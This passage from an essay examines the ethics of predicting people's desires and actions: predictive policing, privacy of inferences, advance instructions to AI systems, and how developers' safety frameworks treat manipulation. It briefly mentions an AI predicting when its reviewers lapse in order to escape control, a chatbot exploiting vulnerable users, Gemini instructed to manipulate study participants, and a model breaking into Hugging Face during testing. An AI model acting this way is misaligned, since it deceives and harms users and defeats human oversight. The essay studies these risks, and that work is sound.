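An outside body could make the judgement instead. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes talks about protocols under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the experts would still need time to read each conversation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small group reviewing ChatGPT messages already cannot keep up.

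### Lists of likely offenders

Police have also tried to predict violence by people who have threatened nobody. In 2013 the Chicago police began using a list of 426 people whom an algorithm ranked as most likely to be involved in a shooting, as either attacker or victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this first version for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions Put into Practice*. Three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year were on the list.

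Three in 426 is about 0.7%, nearly 50 times the rate for the whole city. By that measure, the algorithm had identified people at unusually high risk. But more than 99% of them were not murdered that year, and 402 of the 405 victims were not on the list. The list was meant partly to protect people, but Saunders and colleagues found that being on it did not make them less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not listed. It did make them more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because detectives used the list to find suspects.

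Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The police stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general called them unreliable and warned that they could penalise people for arrests that had not led to a conviction.

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was developing the Homicide Prediction Project, since renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The ministry said the work was only research, used data on people with at least one conviction, and would lead to a published report. Statewatch said the documents also covered victims of crime and listed information about mental health, addiction and self-harm as likely to be useful for prediction.

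England and Wales have roughly one homicide per 100,000 people a year. Even if people with convictions were ten times as likely to kill as everyone else, their annual rate would be about 1 in 10,000, and a test with a likelihood ratio of 99 would again be wrong about 99% of the people it flagged. The ministry's tool is unlikely to be nearly that good. The EU has banned using profiling alone to predict that individuals will commit crimes, but its law does not apply in Britain.

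### Acting before the person has chosen

One reason to intervene is to protect the potential victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

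A chatbot company that reads a credible threat seems to be in a similar position to the therapist, since it may be the only one that knows about the threat, and it can easily pass on a warning. However, the therapist had met the patient, could question him and was trained to judge how serious he was. A company reviewer usually has only text from a stranger, who may be writing fiction or venting. The case for this duty is strongest when the messages name a victim or describe preparations, and much weaker when an algorithm has only found that the user resembles past attackers.

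A duty to protect the victim does not imply a right to punish the suspect. In *Time and Punishment*, the philosopher Christopher New (1992) asked what would be wrong with fining a motorist today if the police knew for certain that he would speed tomorrow and could not be caught afterwards. Saul Smilansky (1994) replied in *The Time to Punish* that the motorist is still innocent and can still decide not to speed, and that respecting him as a person means leaving him that chance.

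Smilansky's objection applies even when a prediction is very accurate. If people can cancel a foot movement at the last moment, as in the duel with the computer, someone who plans a murder for next week has far more time to reconsider. A violent impulse may never become an intention.

Defenders of early intervention can answer that detention need not be punishment, since health authorities sometimes quarantine people with a dangerous infection without blaming them. This is a good answer if the state treats detainees as innocent people who lose their freedom to protect others, and gives them comfortable conditions, a quick review and compensation. Holding someone in a Brazilian jail for 54 days looks more like punishment than quarantine.

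Some philosophers think a prediction can wrong a person before anyone acts on it. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months and gets through a reception without drinking. A guest spills wine on the person's sleeve, and at home their spouse smells it and concludes that they have relapsed. Basu and Schroeder argue that the belief itself wrongs the person, even though the spouse has evidence for it. On this view, holding a belief that could harm someone requires more evidence.

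Critics reply that beliefs should follow the evidence, even when they are hurtful. But if a system gives someone a 1% chance of attacking, the evidence is that they almost certainly won't. The wrongful belief arises when staff turn that 1% into the label "high risk" and treat the person as a future attacker. Showing staff the number would make that mistake less common. It would not help someone whose score comes mainly from other people's conduct, and who can reasonably object to being judged by what others did.

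In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more practical case against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide how to treat the person based on the prediction. They argue that seven recurring flaws undermine these systems' claim to legitimacy unless the developers can show that they have avoided them.

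Several of the flaws apply to Chicago. Good predictions do not necessarily lead to good decisions, and identifying people at high risk did not make them safer. Developers often have to predict something other than what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. People also need a way to contest a decision, which takes staff and time and reduces the savings that justified automation. It is hard to imagine what evidence would refute a forecast that someone will be involved in a shooting next year.

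The argument applies less to a reviewer who reads an explicit threat, because the reviewer is judging what the user wrote rather than what similar people did. The argument also doesn't show that human judgement is better than an algorithm. Spittal and colleagues found the algorithms about as accurate as older risk questionnaires, which have the same problem with rare events. Offering care to every patient avoids having to sort them by risk, but police can't protect every citizen from murder in the same way.

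### Help instead of force

Many objections to acting on weak predictions seem to disappear if the action is an offer of help. Horvitz's rule for when a system should act supports this up to a point. At the 6% positive predictive value for suicide, intervening is worthwhile if the harm to someone who didn't need it is less than about a sixteenth of the benefit to someone who did. A friendly phone call easily meets that condition, but forced admission to hospital may not.

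Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective if the test caught at least 17% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other people, and a course of cognitive behavioural therapy if it caught at least 36%. The pooled algorithms for suicide caught 45% at that false positive rate, so they meet both requirements. Spittal and colleagues still object that people below the cut-off, including most of those who go on to harm themselves, would miss out. That objection is strong if a hospital takes resources from everyone else to treat the people it has flagged, but much weaker if the follow-up contact is added to decent care for all.

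An offer of help can still do harm when it comes from the police. The Chicago programme sent officers to the homes of people on the list to warn them and offer services. *Heat Listed* (Stroud, 2021) describes a 2013 visit to one of them, Robert McDaniel, by a group that included a social worker. Neighbours saw the police at his door and suspected that he was an informant. McDaniel was later shot twice, and he blames the visit. One man's account can't prove the cause, but acting on a prediction that someone will be involved in a shooting could plausibly help to cause one.

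An offer of help avoids the objections to punishment only if the person can refuse it without consequences and it doesn't reveal the prediction to people who might act on it. Otherwise the help is a form of surveillance, and it gives someone troubled by violent thoughts a reason to stop telling anyone about them. Even a private offer requires monitoring the person first, so it still raises questions about confidentiality and consent.

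People can give some instructions in advance about how a company should act on predictions about them. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify when the user might need support. A false alarm would still be embarrassing, but it would go to someone the user had chosen. This option offers little protection to other people, because someone planning an attack has no reason to sign up.

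## Consent and privacy when desires are inferred

Someone who names a trusted contact agrees to one particular use of a prediction about them. Most consent to data processing is much vaguer, because people agree to let a company collect their data, usually before anyone knows what the company will infer from it.

Suppose our bettor lets a budgeting app read their bank transactions. A year later, the company trains a model that can predict from the timing of small transfers when a customer is about to gamble. The bettor could not have considered this when they agreed, because the model did not exist yet. They may never have noticed the pattern, in which case they could not have decided to keep it private.

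Refusing to share data might not protect people from having their desires inferred. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff points out that companies can train predictive models on one group of people and then apply them to anyone. He compares sharing data to driving a car, which pollutes the air for other people too. But halving the number of cars makes the air much cleaner, while half as many users may still provide enough data for a model that works on everybody. Philosophers call such cases "privacy dependencies", and *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Munch and Mainz, examines whether they should change our view of the right to privacy.

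A company needs some information about a person to make predictions about them, but people can't always withhold it. In Mühlhoff's example, patients donate voice recordings to help psychiatrists build a model that detects depression. The psychiatrists then share the model with a company that analyses job interviews, which uses it to predict the mental health of applicants who never donated a recording. If an applicant refuses the analysis, the employer can consider someone else.

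### What ordinary text gives away

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the first broad demonstration that language models can infer what people have not disclosed. They showed nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Removing personal details with anonymisation software did not prevent the inferences.

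The researchers did not have answers from the users, so they checked the models against their own reading of each profile. The 85% therefore measures agreement with attentive people who could look things up online. It can't show whether a model detects traits that such readers miss.

Zaman and Garimella had better data for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people openly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to infer these facts from the rest. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the model's guesses were right with the share of true cases it found.

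| | Always giving the most common answer | Simpler statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model correctly predicted someone's gender or country, it usually needed only the first 5% of their messages. The country score probably overstates how well the model could infer country, because someone who writes in Portuguese is likely to be from Brazil. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names. The language model was barely better than the simpler model at predicting age.

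The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to infer that people who asked technical questions were male and that people whose English was fluent were American. It identified only half of the women as women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being that old. When the model is wrong about people, their real traits stay private, in a sense, but a company may still treat them according to the wrong ones.

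A model's stated confidence does not reliably reveal such mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Three models did about as well as chance, though their average stated confidence was 73 to 88%. Lee deliberately chose a teenager's answer that sounded formal and adult, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

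Personality may be harder to infer than country or gender. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) studied 668 ChatGPT users in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, and Desmarais (2026) reports accuracy of up to 60%. How good that is depends on how many categories the model chose from and how common each one was.

None of these traits is a desire. The closest evidence on desires comes from *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the user model behind Gumbo, the assistant that watches the screen, to infer people's identity, goals, habits and relationships from their ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77% of them accurate. On average they were comfortable with the inferences and more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable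 with at least one.

On average, participants rated their comfort with intrusive inferences at 3.17 out of 5 when they expected the inference and 1.74 when it surprised them. One woman did not dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she had not realised that her conversations could reveal it. The study had only 18 participants, all willing to upload their chat histories, so the averages are weak evidence about the public. Still, if even keen users are surprised by what their own messages reveal, they can't have considered it when they accepted the terms.

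### Predictive privacy and reasonable inferences

Mühlhoff proposes extending privacy to cover predictions. In his first definition, someone violates a person's "predictive privacy" by predicting personal information about them, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be correct, so a lender who wrongly infers that a customer is a gambler and refuses them a loan has still violated their predictive privacy. Mühlhoff includes the condition about unequal treatment partly to exclude the harmless everyday guesses people privately make about each other.

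This definition still relies on what the individual knows and wants, so a company might try to satisfy it with another consent checkbox. Mühlhoff therefore adds a collective version, in which predictive privacy is how well a community is protected against the predictive abilities of large data processors. He compares predictive models to guns, which are dangerous enough to justify regulating who may own them as well as how people use them. With the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, he proposes limiting the use of a model to purposes compatible with those for which people gave their data. Under this rule, the psychiatrists could not pass their depression model to a recruitment company.

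The rule would also hinder some welcome uses. A betting company with a model trained to predict which customers will leave might need new permission to use it to find people who are trying to stop gambling. That seems acceptable, since the company could ask for permission and explain why.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, focus on the conclusions that companies draw. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which either threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

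- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The people affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt don't accept that a practice is justified because users have come to expect it.

The second requirement matters most for our bettor. The fact that someone is about to bet is plainly relevant to an app they installed to help them stop. It is also relevant to a casino's advertising because it would raise sales, but that is hardly an acceptable reason to infer it. To meet the third requirement, companies should have to report what share of their alarms are correct, since overall accuracy means little when the predicted act is rare.

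An inferred desire would be hard to challenge. A customer can use bank statements to show that they did not place a bet, but their best evidence that they did not want to is usually their own word, which a company could dismiss as denial. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems fairer, because it chose to draw the inference.

### Don't people do this all the time?

People constantly infer each other's wishes, and being a good friend requires it. For example, a host might notice that a guest is tired and offer to call a taxi. It would be odd to expect the host to ask permission before noticing.

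In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) generalises this intuition, arguing that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work, which Smith did not realise he was revealing. Mainz finds it hard to see how legitimate steps could lead to an illegitimate result. If they could, Tom would have violated Smith's rights merely by having a thought, and Mainz doubts that a thought can violate anyone's rights.

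Mainz applies the same principle to machine learning, but the argument about thoughts is weaker there. Tom could hardly avoid his conclusion once he had heard about the dialysis, whereas a company chooses to build a model, run it on millions of people and store the results. The argument about legitimate steps is also weak, because harmless steps can add up to something harmful. A neighbour may notice when someone leaves the house, but writing down every departure for a year is worse than just noticing each one.

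The principle also leaves open what counts as obtaining information legitimately. Mainz accepts that Tom might have obtained the information by deception if he had asked about the dialysis because he knew, and Smith did not, what the answer would reveal. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that steers friendly conversations to extract clues about the user, and for the same reason its inferences would probably not be protected on Mainz's account. Consent obtained through a clause hidden in long terms and conditions may be little better.

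If a friend guesses that our bettor is tempted tonight, the bettor can see that the friend is worried and say, "I'm fine, I'm only checking the football." A wrong guess by the friend affects one person. A bank whose model wrongly labels 1% of ten million customers as likely gamblers misjudges 100,000 people, and they can't correct the mistake if they don't know about the label. The bank also has power over the bettor, who needs an account more than the bank needs this customer. The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others’ secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026) gives a more ordinary example of such power, a shop that uses an algorithm's inferences about each customer to set grocery prices.

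Scale and secrecy make inferences by companies harder to control, but a single inference by an individual can also do serious harm if that person has power over the other. For example, a violent partner who guesses that someone plans to leave can hurt them without a large database or a secret model.

Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were also more comfortable with the chatbot company using an inference (an average of 3.75 out of 5) than with advertisers using it (2.58) or outside apps acting on it (2.34). Some saw the chatbot company as a partner they had chosen, and advertisers and outside apps as parties they had not agreed to deal with. Agreeing to a conversation is therefore poor evidence that someone consents to another company acting on what it reveals.

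### Freedom of thought and unformed impulses

The moral claims to mental privacy and freedom of thought apply more directly to desires than to facts such as a person's age or country. Mental privacy is a claim to control who learns about one's mental states. Freedom of thought is a claim to form and reject thoughts without punishment, coercion or manipulation. Human rights law allows limits on speech and conduct but treats the freedom to hold a thought as absolute, because a thought that nobody acts on harms no one else.

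The case for protecting an unformed impulse seems strong. Someone who says "I'd like a bet tonight" chooses the words and the listener, and can add "but stop me if I try". When a phone detects the same urge, the person makes none of these choices, and may reject the urge before becoming fully aware of it. If other people respond to the urge first, the person loses some of their chance to decide whether to act on it.

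A spoken wish can be far more sensitive than an impulse. A patient's statement to a doctor that they want to die deserves more protection than a passing urge to eat a biscuit. Impulses also reveal less about a person's settled character, so exposing one may do less damage, provided that everyone who learns of it understands how little it means. An employer who sees "urge to gamble: 80%" would probably overestimate what it reveals about the employee.

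It makes sense to give impulses extra protection against particular uses. Nobody should treat a detected urge as a request, a confession or evidence of bad character. A recovery app could still detect an urge and help its user resist it, if the user had asked it to.

### Are brain data special?

People can't stop their brains from responding the way they can stop typing. Some brain signals appear before a person is aware of them, so the person can't withhold them. The legal scholar and ethicist Nita Farahany told Scientific American that the companies developing implants all hope to move beyond the brain's movement areas towards the "subconscious precursor to thought". These are good reasons to treat brain recordings with particular care.

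Today, a chat history usually reveals much more about a person than a headset does. Ordinary messages can show what someone fears, whom they love and what they plan to do next week. It is also easier to stop wearing a headset than to give up a phone.

Farahany and the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca worry that laws protecting raw neural data won't cover the inferences companies draw by combining those data with other digital records. Ienca thinks the data economy already violates people's privacy and their "cognitive liberty", roughly their right to control their own minds, and that adding brain data would make this much worse. On this view, the source of an inference matters less than its content. If a company infers that our bettor is about to relapse, the harm is much the same whether the evidence came from a headband, a bank account or typing speed.

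Brain recordings may still need extra protection when people can't easily remove the device, as with an implant or a headset that an employer requires. Farahany now worries more about what AI does on the device than about data leaving it. When a chatbot drafts most of what an implant user says, the patterns in its writing could gradually shape how that person thinks. This could limit freedom of thought even if the brain data stayed private.

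In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit in New York, analysed the data policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Nearly all of them claimed complete control over the data that users provided, so most can use it as they please, including by selling it. The companies may not currently do everything their policies allow. But future models could extract much more from a recording made today, and customers who accepted such terms have no say in what the companies will look for.

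### Ulysses and the betting app

The discussion so far treats consent as something a person gives once. But people may want one thing before an impulse arises and another when it does. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

An advance instruction to an AI system works in a similar way. Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, has asked whether a user might one day enable a feature that acts on their behalf "without their consent". This describes Ulysses' arrangement quite well, though it sounds contradictory, because he had agreed in advance that the crew should ignore him.

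The argument for honouring such an instruction is that the person predicted the later protest. If the crew had untied Ulysses as soon as he asked, the ropes would have been useless. Someone who knows they give in at 23:40 has a good reason to want help that doesn't depend on what they say then.

The argument for honouring the present refusal is also strong. The bettor knows things tonight that they did not know last month, and the earlier decision is not wiser just because it came first. They may have changed their mind for good reasons, or have signed the instruction under pressure from a spouse. The system can't reliably distinguish these situations from an urge to bet. Whoever enforces the instruction also gains power over an adult who is saying no, and might abuse it.

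The weight the refusal deserves depends on what the system would do. The refusal matters little if the assistant only declines to open a betting app, but if it locks the phone, the bettor needs a way to override the lock. If the instruction allows others to restrain or medicate a person, that person's present "no" should normally prevail, unless their life is in danger and they clearly can't make the decision.

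It is reasonable for a system to treat an advance instruction as binding if it meets three conditions. The instruction should be specific enough that the person knew what they were agreeing to. The person should be able to cancel it, but only after a delay, which gives an urge time to pass without trapping someone who has really changed their mind. And following it should do limited harm if it turns out to be a mistake.

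A good instruction from our bettor might be "Block betting apps and payments to betting sites from 22:00 to 08:00 for the next three months, but always let me withdraw my money." An instruction to "do whatever it takes to stop me gambling" is too vague, and could lead the assistant to freeze the bettor's bank card when they need it to pay for a taxi home.

If half of all betting urges end within 20 minutes, roughly as in the study of everyday temptations, and half of those remaining end in each further 20 minutes, an hour's delay before a cancellation takes effect would outlast seven out of eight urges. A 24-hour delay would outlast more, but a bettor who cancelled at 23:40 would get access back at 23:40 the next night, when they were most likely to want to bet. It would be better to ask them to confirm the cancellation the following afternoon.

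This instruction doesn't require any prediction, because the block would start at 22:00 every night. The assistant would not need to monitor the bettor's mood, messages or typing. A predictive version could leave the apps available on most evenings and block them only when the risk was high, but it would need constant monitoring and would make more mistakes. The bettor may reasonably prefer either. If they choose the predictive version, the company should use the monitoring data only to carry out the instruction, since an advertiser could use the same data to time its offers.

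### Children and people in crisis

A child can make a promise, but may not understand what they are giving up by binding their later self. If a parent sets the limit, it is the parent's decision rather than the child's advance instruction. A parent can still justify blocking betting for a 12-year-old without knowing what the child truly prefers. But the parent's authority should shrink as the child grows up, and it does not entitle the parent to know everything a system infers about the child. A system that told parents about a 16-year-old's suspected sexual orientation could put that teenager in danger.

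Companies also have to infer which users are children. A chatbot that mistakes a 17-year-old's formal writing for an adult's might remove protections against gambling adverts, but demanding identity documents from everyone would mean collecting even more sensitive data. When the evidence is unclear, it is usually safer to keep the protections on and let adults who object prove their age.

People in a mental health crisis may refuse help that they asked for when they were well. Suppose a woman has told her chatbot to contact her sister if she says she is about to kill herself. She later says so, and adds, "Don't tell my sister." The system should probably still contact the sister, because the woman's earlier instruction was specific, a phone call does limited harm, and waiting until tomorrow could be too late.

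Her refusal might still reflect something new, such as a quarrel with her sister or the fact that the sister's husband caused the crisis. The system could ask whether she would prefer another person she named in advance, which gives her some control without abandoning the plan. It should act on what she says rather than on a risk score alone, because most alarms based on such scores are false.

If she had left no instruction, an emergency might still justify calling for help against her wishes. The justification would be the danger to her life, and an algorithm's prediction that she would be grateful should not be treated as her consent.

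## Evaluating the prediction of people as a safety-relevant capability

Consent can limit what a company does with predictions about people, but a developer must first decide whether to test a new model's ability to make them. The large developers already test for some dangerous abilities and have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a threshold for predicting people. The closest risk they list is manipulation, and both call their approach to it exploratory.

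There is a good case for testing how well models predict people, but a weak one for ranking this ability alongside help with biological weapons.

### What the developers track

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a potentially severe risk. It stopped in April 2025, with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be on the list, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

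- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it.

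OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In its announcement, it said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The old framework's highest threshold for persuasion described content that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief, and a model that powerful would be dangerous however society responded. An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that removing persuasion from the framework was reasonable, because manipulation is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

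A year later, new rules in California and the European Union led OpenAI to address manipulation again. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it complies with those rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It sets three risk tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

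That makes sense for organised propaganda, which leaves traces such as networks of fake accounts. It is less convincing for private conversations. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings encouraged only the vulnerable users and justified its advice as kindness. Someone reading a sample of its conversations could therefore easily miss the problem.

Monitoring also works only when it is switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its capabilities. Early testing should prevent this kind of mistake.

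Google DeepMind went further in September 2025 and announced a threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. A company representative told Axios that new tests for this ability would include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

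The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. It adds lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. Google recommends only moderate security for a model that crosses the threshold, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that a "threat actor" uses the model to cause harm. This category covers a foreign propaganda agency, but it does not fit well when an assistant learns from ordinary feedback to exploit its own users, because nobody set out to misuse the assistant.

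The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also treats harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that European rules define manipulation mainly by the harm that results. Before a model is released, that harm has not happened yet, so testers also have to look at the model's methods.

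The Code's definition includes personalised targeting, which is the closest any of these documents comes to covering the prediction of individuals. OpenAI's definition is similar but omits personalised targeting, and Google's omits it too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, though its *Path to Astra* says it was still applying the framework to its Astra model on 1 September. Cyberattacks and the Hugging Face breach prompted the rewrite, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover prediction.

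### Would prediction meet OpenAI's criteria?

Predicting people meets the criterion of plausibility because it is easy to imagine how it could lead to severe harm. A government could use private messages to predict who will join a protest and arrest them beforehand. Terrorists could search for the one laboratory worker who is angry, in debt and open to a bribe. An AI system trying to escape control could predict when its human reviewers would stop reading carefully. In each case, a person or the AI system would also have to act on the prediction.

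Prediction is easier to measure than manipulation because a tester can record a forecast and then check what the person does. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Prediction only partly meets this criterion, because a model's score for predicting phone use is weak evidence of whether it could find a corruptible laboratory worker.

Severity is a bigger obstacle. If an assistant exploited people's weak moments and cost each of them $500, it would have to do this to 400 million people to reach the threshold of $200 billion in damage. This is conceivable, since the largest AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, but nearly every user would have to lose a substantial sum. Repression by a government could reach the threshold more easily. The newer governance framework sets lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but applies them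 to a single incident, so losses spread over millions of separate interactions would not count.

Whether the harm is new depends on how one reads the criterion. The Chicago police were ranking likely victims and offenders in 2013, and advertisers were buying access to people's intentions long before 2021. However, OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that cost, and mass prediction from private text probably meets that standard. A secret police force could always assign an officer to read one dissident's letters, but a language model can read everyone's. When Staab and colleagues tested models on Reddit comments, the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

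Most of the harm is gradual and reparable. Gambling losses build up over months, and a company can withdraw a bad assistant. The exceptions, such as a violent partner learning that someone plans to leave, harm one person at a time unless a government or a large company routinely uses predictions in this way.

So prediction, as companies are likely to use it, doesn't meet the criteria for severity and speed. OpenAI can reasonably leave it off a list of potential catastrophes, but it can still do harm. Nothing that could happen to our bettor, even losing their house, would qualify for that list.

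OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories" for abilities that don't meet the criteria but still need study. The list includes some abilities because they could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Predicting people would fit well on this list, since an AI system that can predict its reviewers may get past them more easily.

### Does knowing someone make it easier to influence them?

Much of the worry about prediction assumes that information about a person makes a system better at influencing them. Experiments have produced conflicting results, and Akbulut and colleagues summarise two of the studies. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored by generative AI to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran large experiments on political persuasion and found that personalisation had only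 a small effect, and that the models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of facts.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because the researchers defined and carried out personalisation differently. Another possibility is that personalisation helps only to the extent that the predictions behind it are right. A simple calculation illustrates this.

Suppose a campaign has several messages that work equally well on average, but each person responds better to some than to others. Let s be the typical spread of these individual responses and r the correlation between predicted and real responses. If the responses follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, sending each person the message with the best prediction gains

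r × s × m

where m is 0.56 for a choice between two messages and 1.54 for a choice among ten. With a spread of 5 percentage points, the gains are as follows.

| Correlation (r) | Gain with 2 messages | Gain with 10 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.6 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |

The spread is invented, but the table shows how the same method could have a negligible effect in one study and a clear effect in another. It also suggests that the effect could grow, because language models can write ten versions of a message as easily as two, and better predictions would raise r.

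Digital twins could in principle predict which message will influence a person most, by testing each message on a model of that person first. The published evidence that they can do this is weak. Twins built from long questionnaires reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Predicting which of two messages will influence a person more is probably harder than predicting an answer, because it requires estimating the difference between two responses. Twins are better at predicting average effects, but finding the message that works best overall requires no knowledge of any individual.

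All of this concerns what to say, but a system that predicts people can also choose when to say it and to whom, which may matter more for impulses. The casino advert that reaches our bettor at 23:40 can be the same one everyone else sees, because it works through its timing. An experiment that compares tailored and untailored messages at a random time of day would miss this effect. The Hackenburg result is therefore good evidence that personal data adds little to a political argument, but weak evidence about how well a system could exploit a moment of temptation.

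### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed manipulation test that a developer has published, using the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in total and covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated a policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five turns while it secretly argued for one side. In half of these chats, the researchers had told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

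Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up part of their bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds for each chat group divided by the odds for the people who read cards. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means that the chat made no difference. A star marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

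| Outcome | Instruction to the model | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew much stronger | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Changed sides | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
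| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up bonus money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Persuade without deceiving | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. In the policy studies, 31% of people who read cards against their own view changed sides, compared with 49% of those who talked to the manipulative model. That difference is large, but its odds ratio of 2.10 does not mean that the share doubled. In finance, the share who invested their bonus rose from 52% to 62%.

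The model changed people's views more reliably than their behaviour. It was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where people who chatted with the non-deceptive version were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read cards. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

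Results also varied between countries, particularly between India and the other two. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or sign up, even though their existing views strengthened less. A developer that tested only Americans, or measured only opinions, would have missed this.

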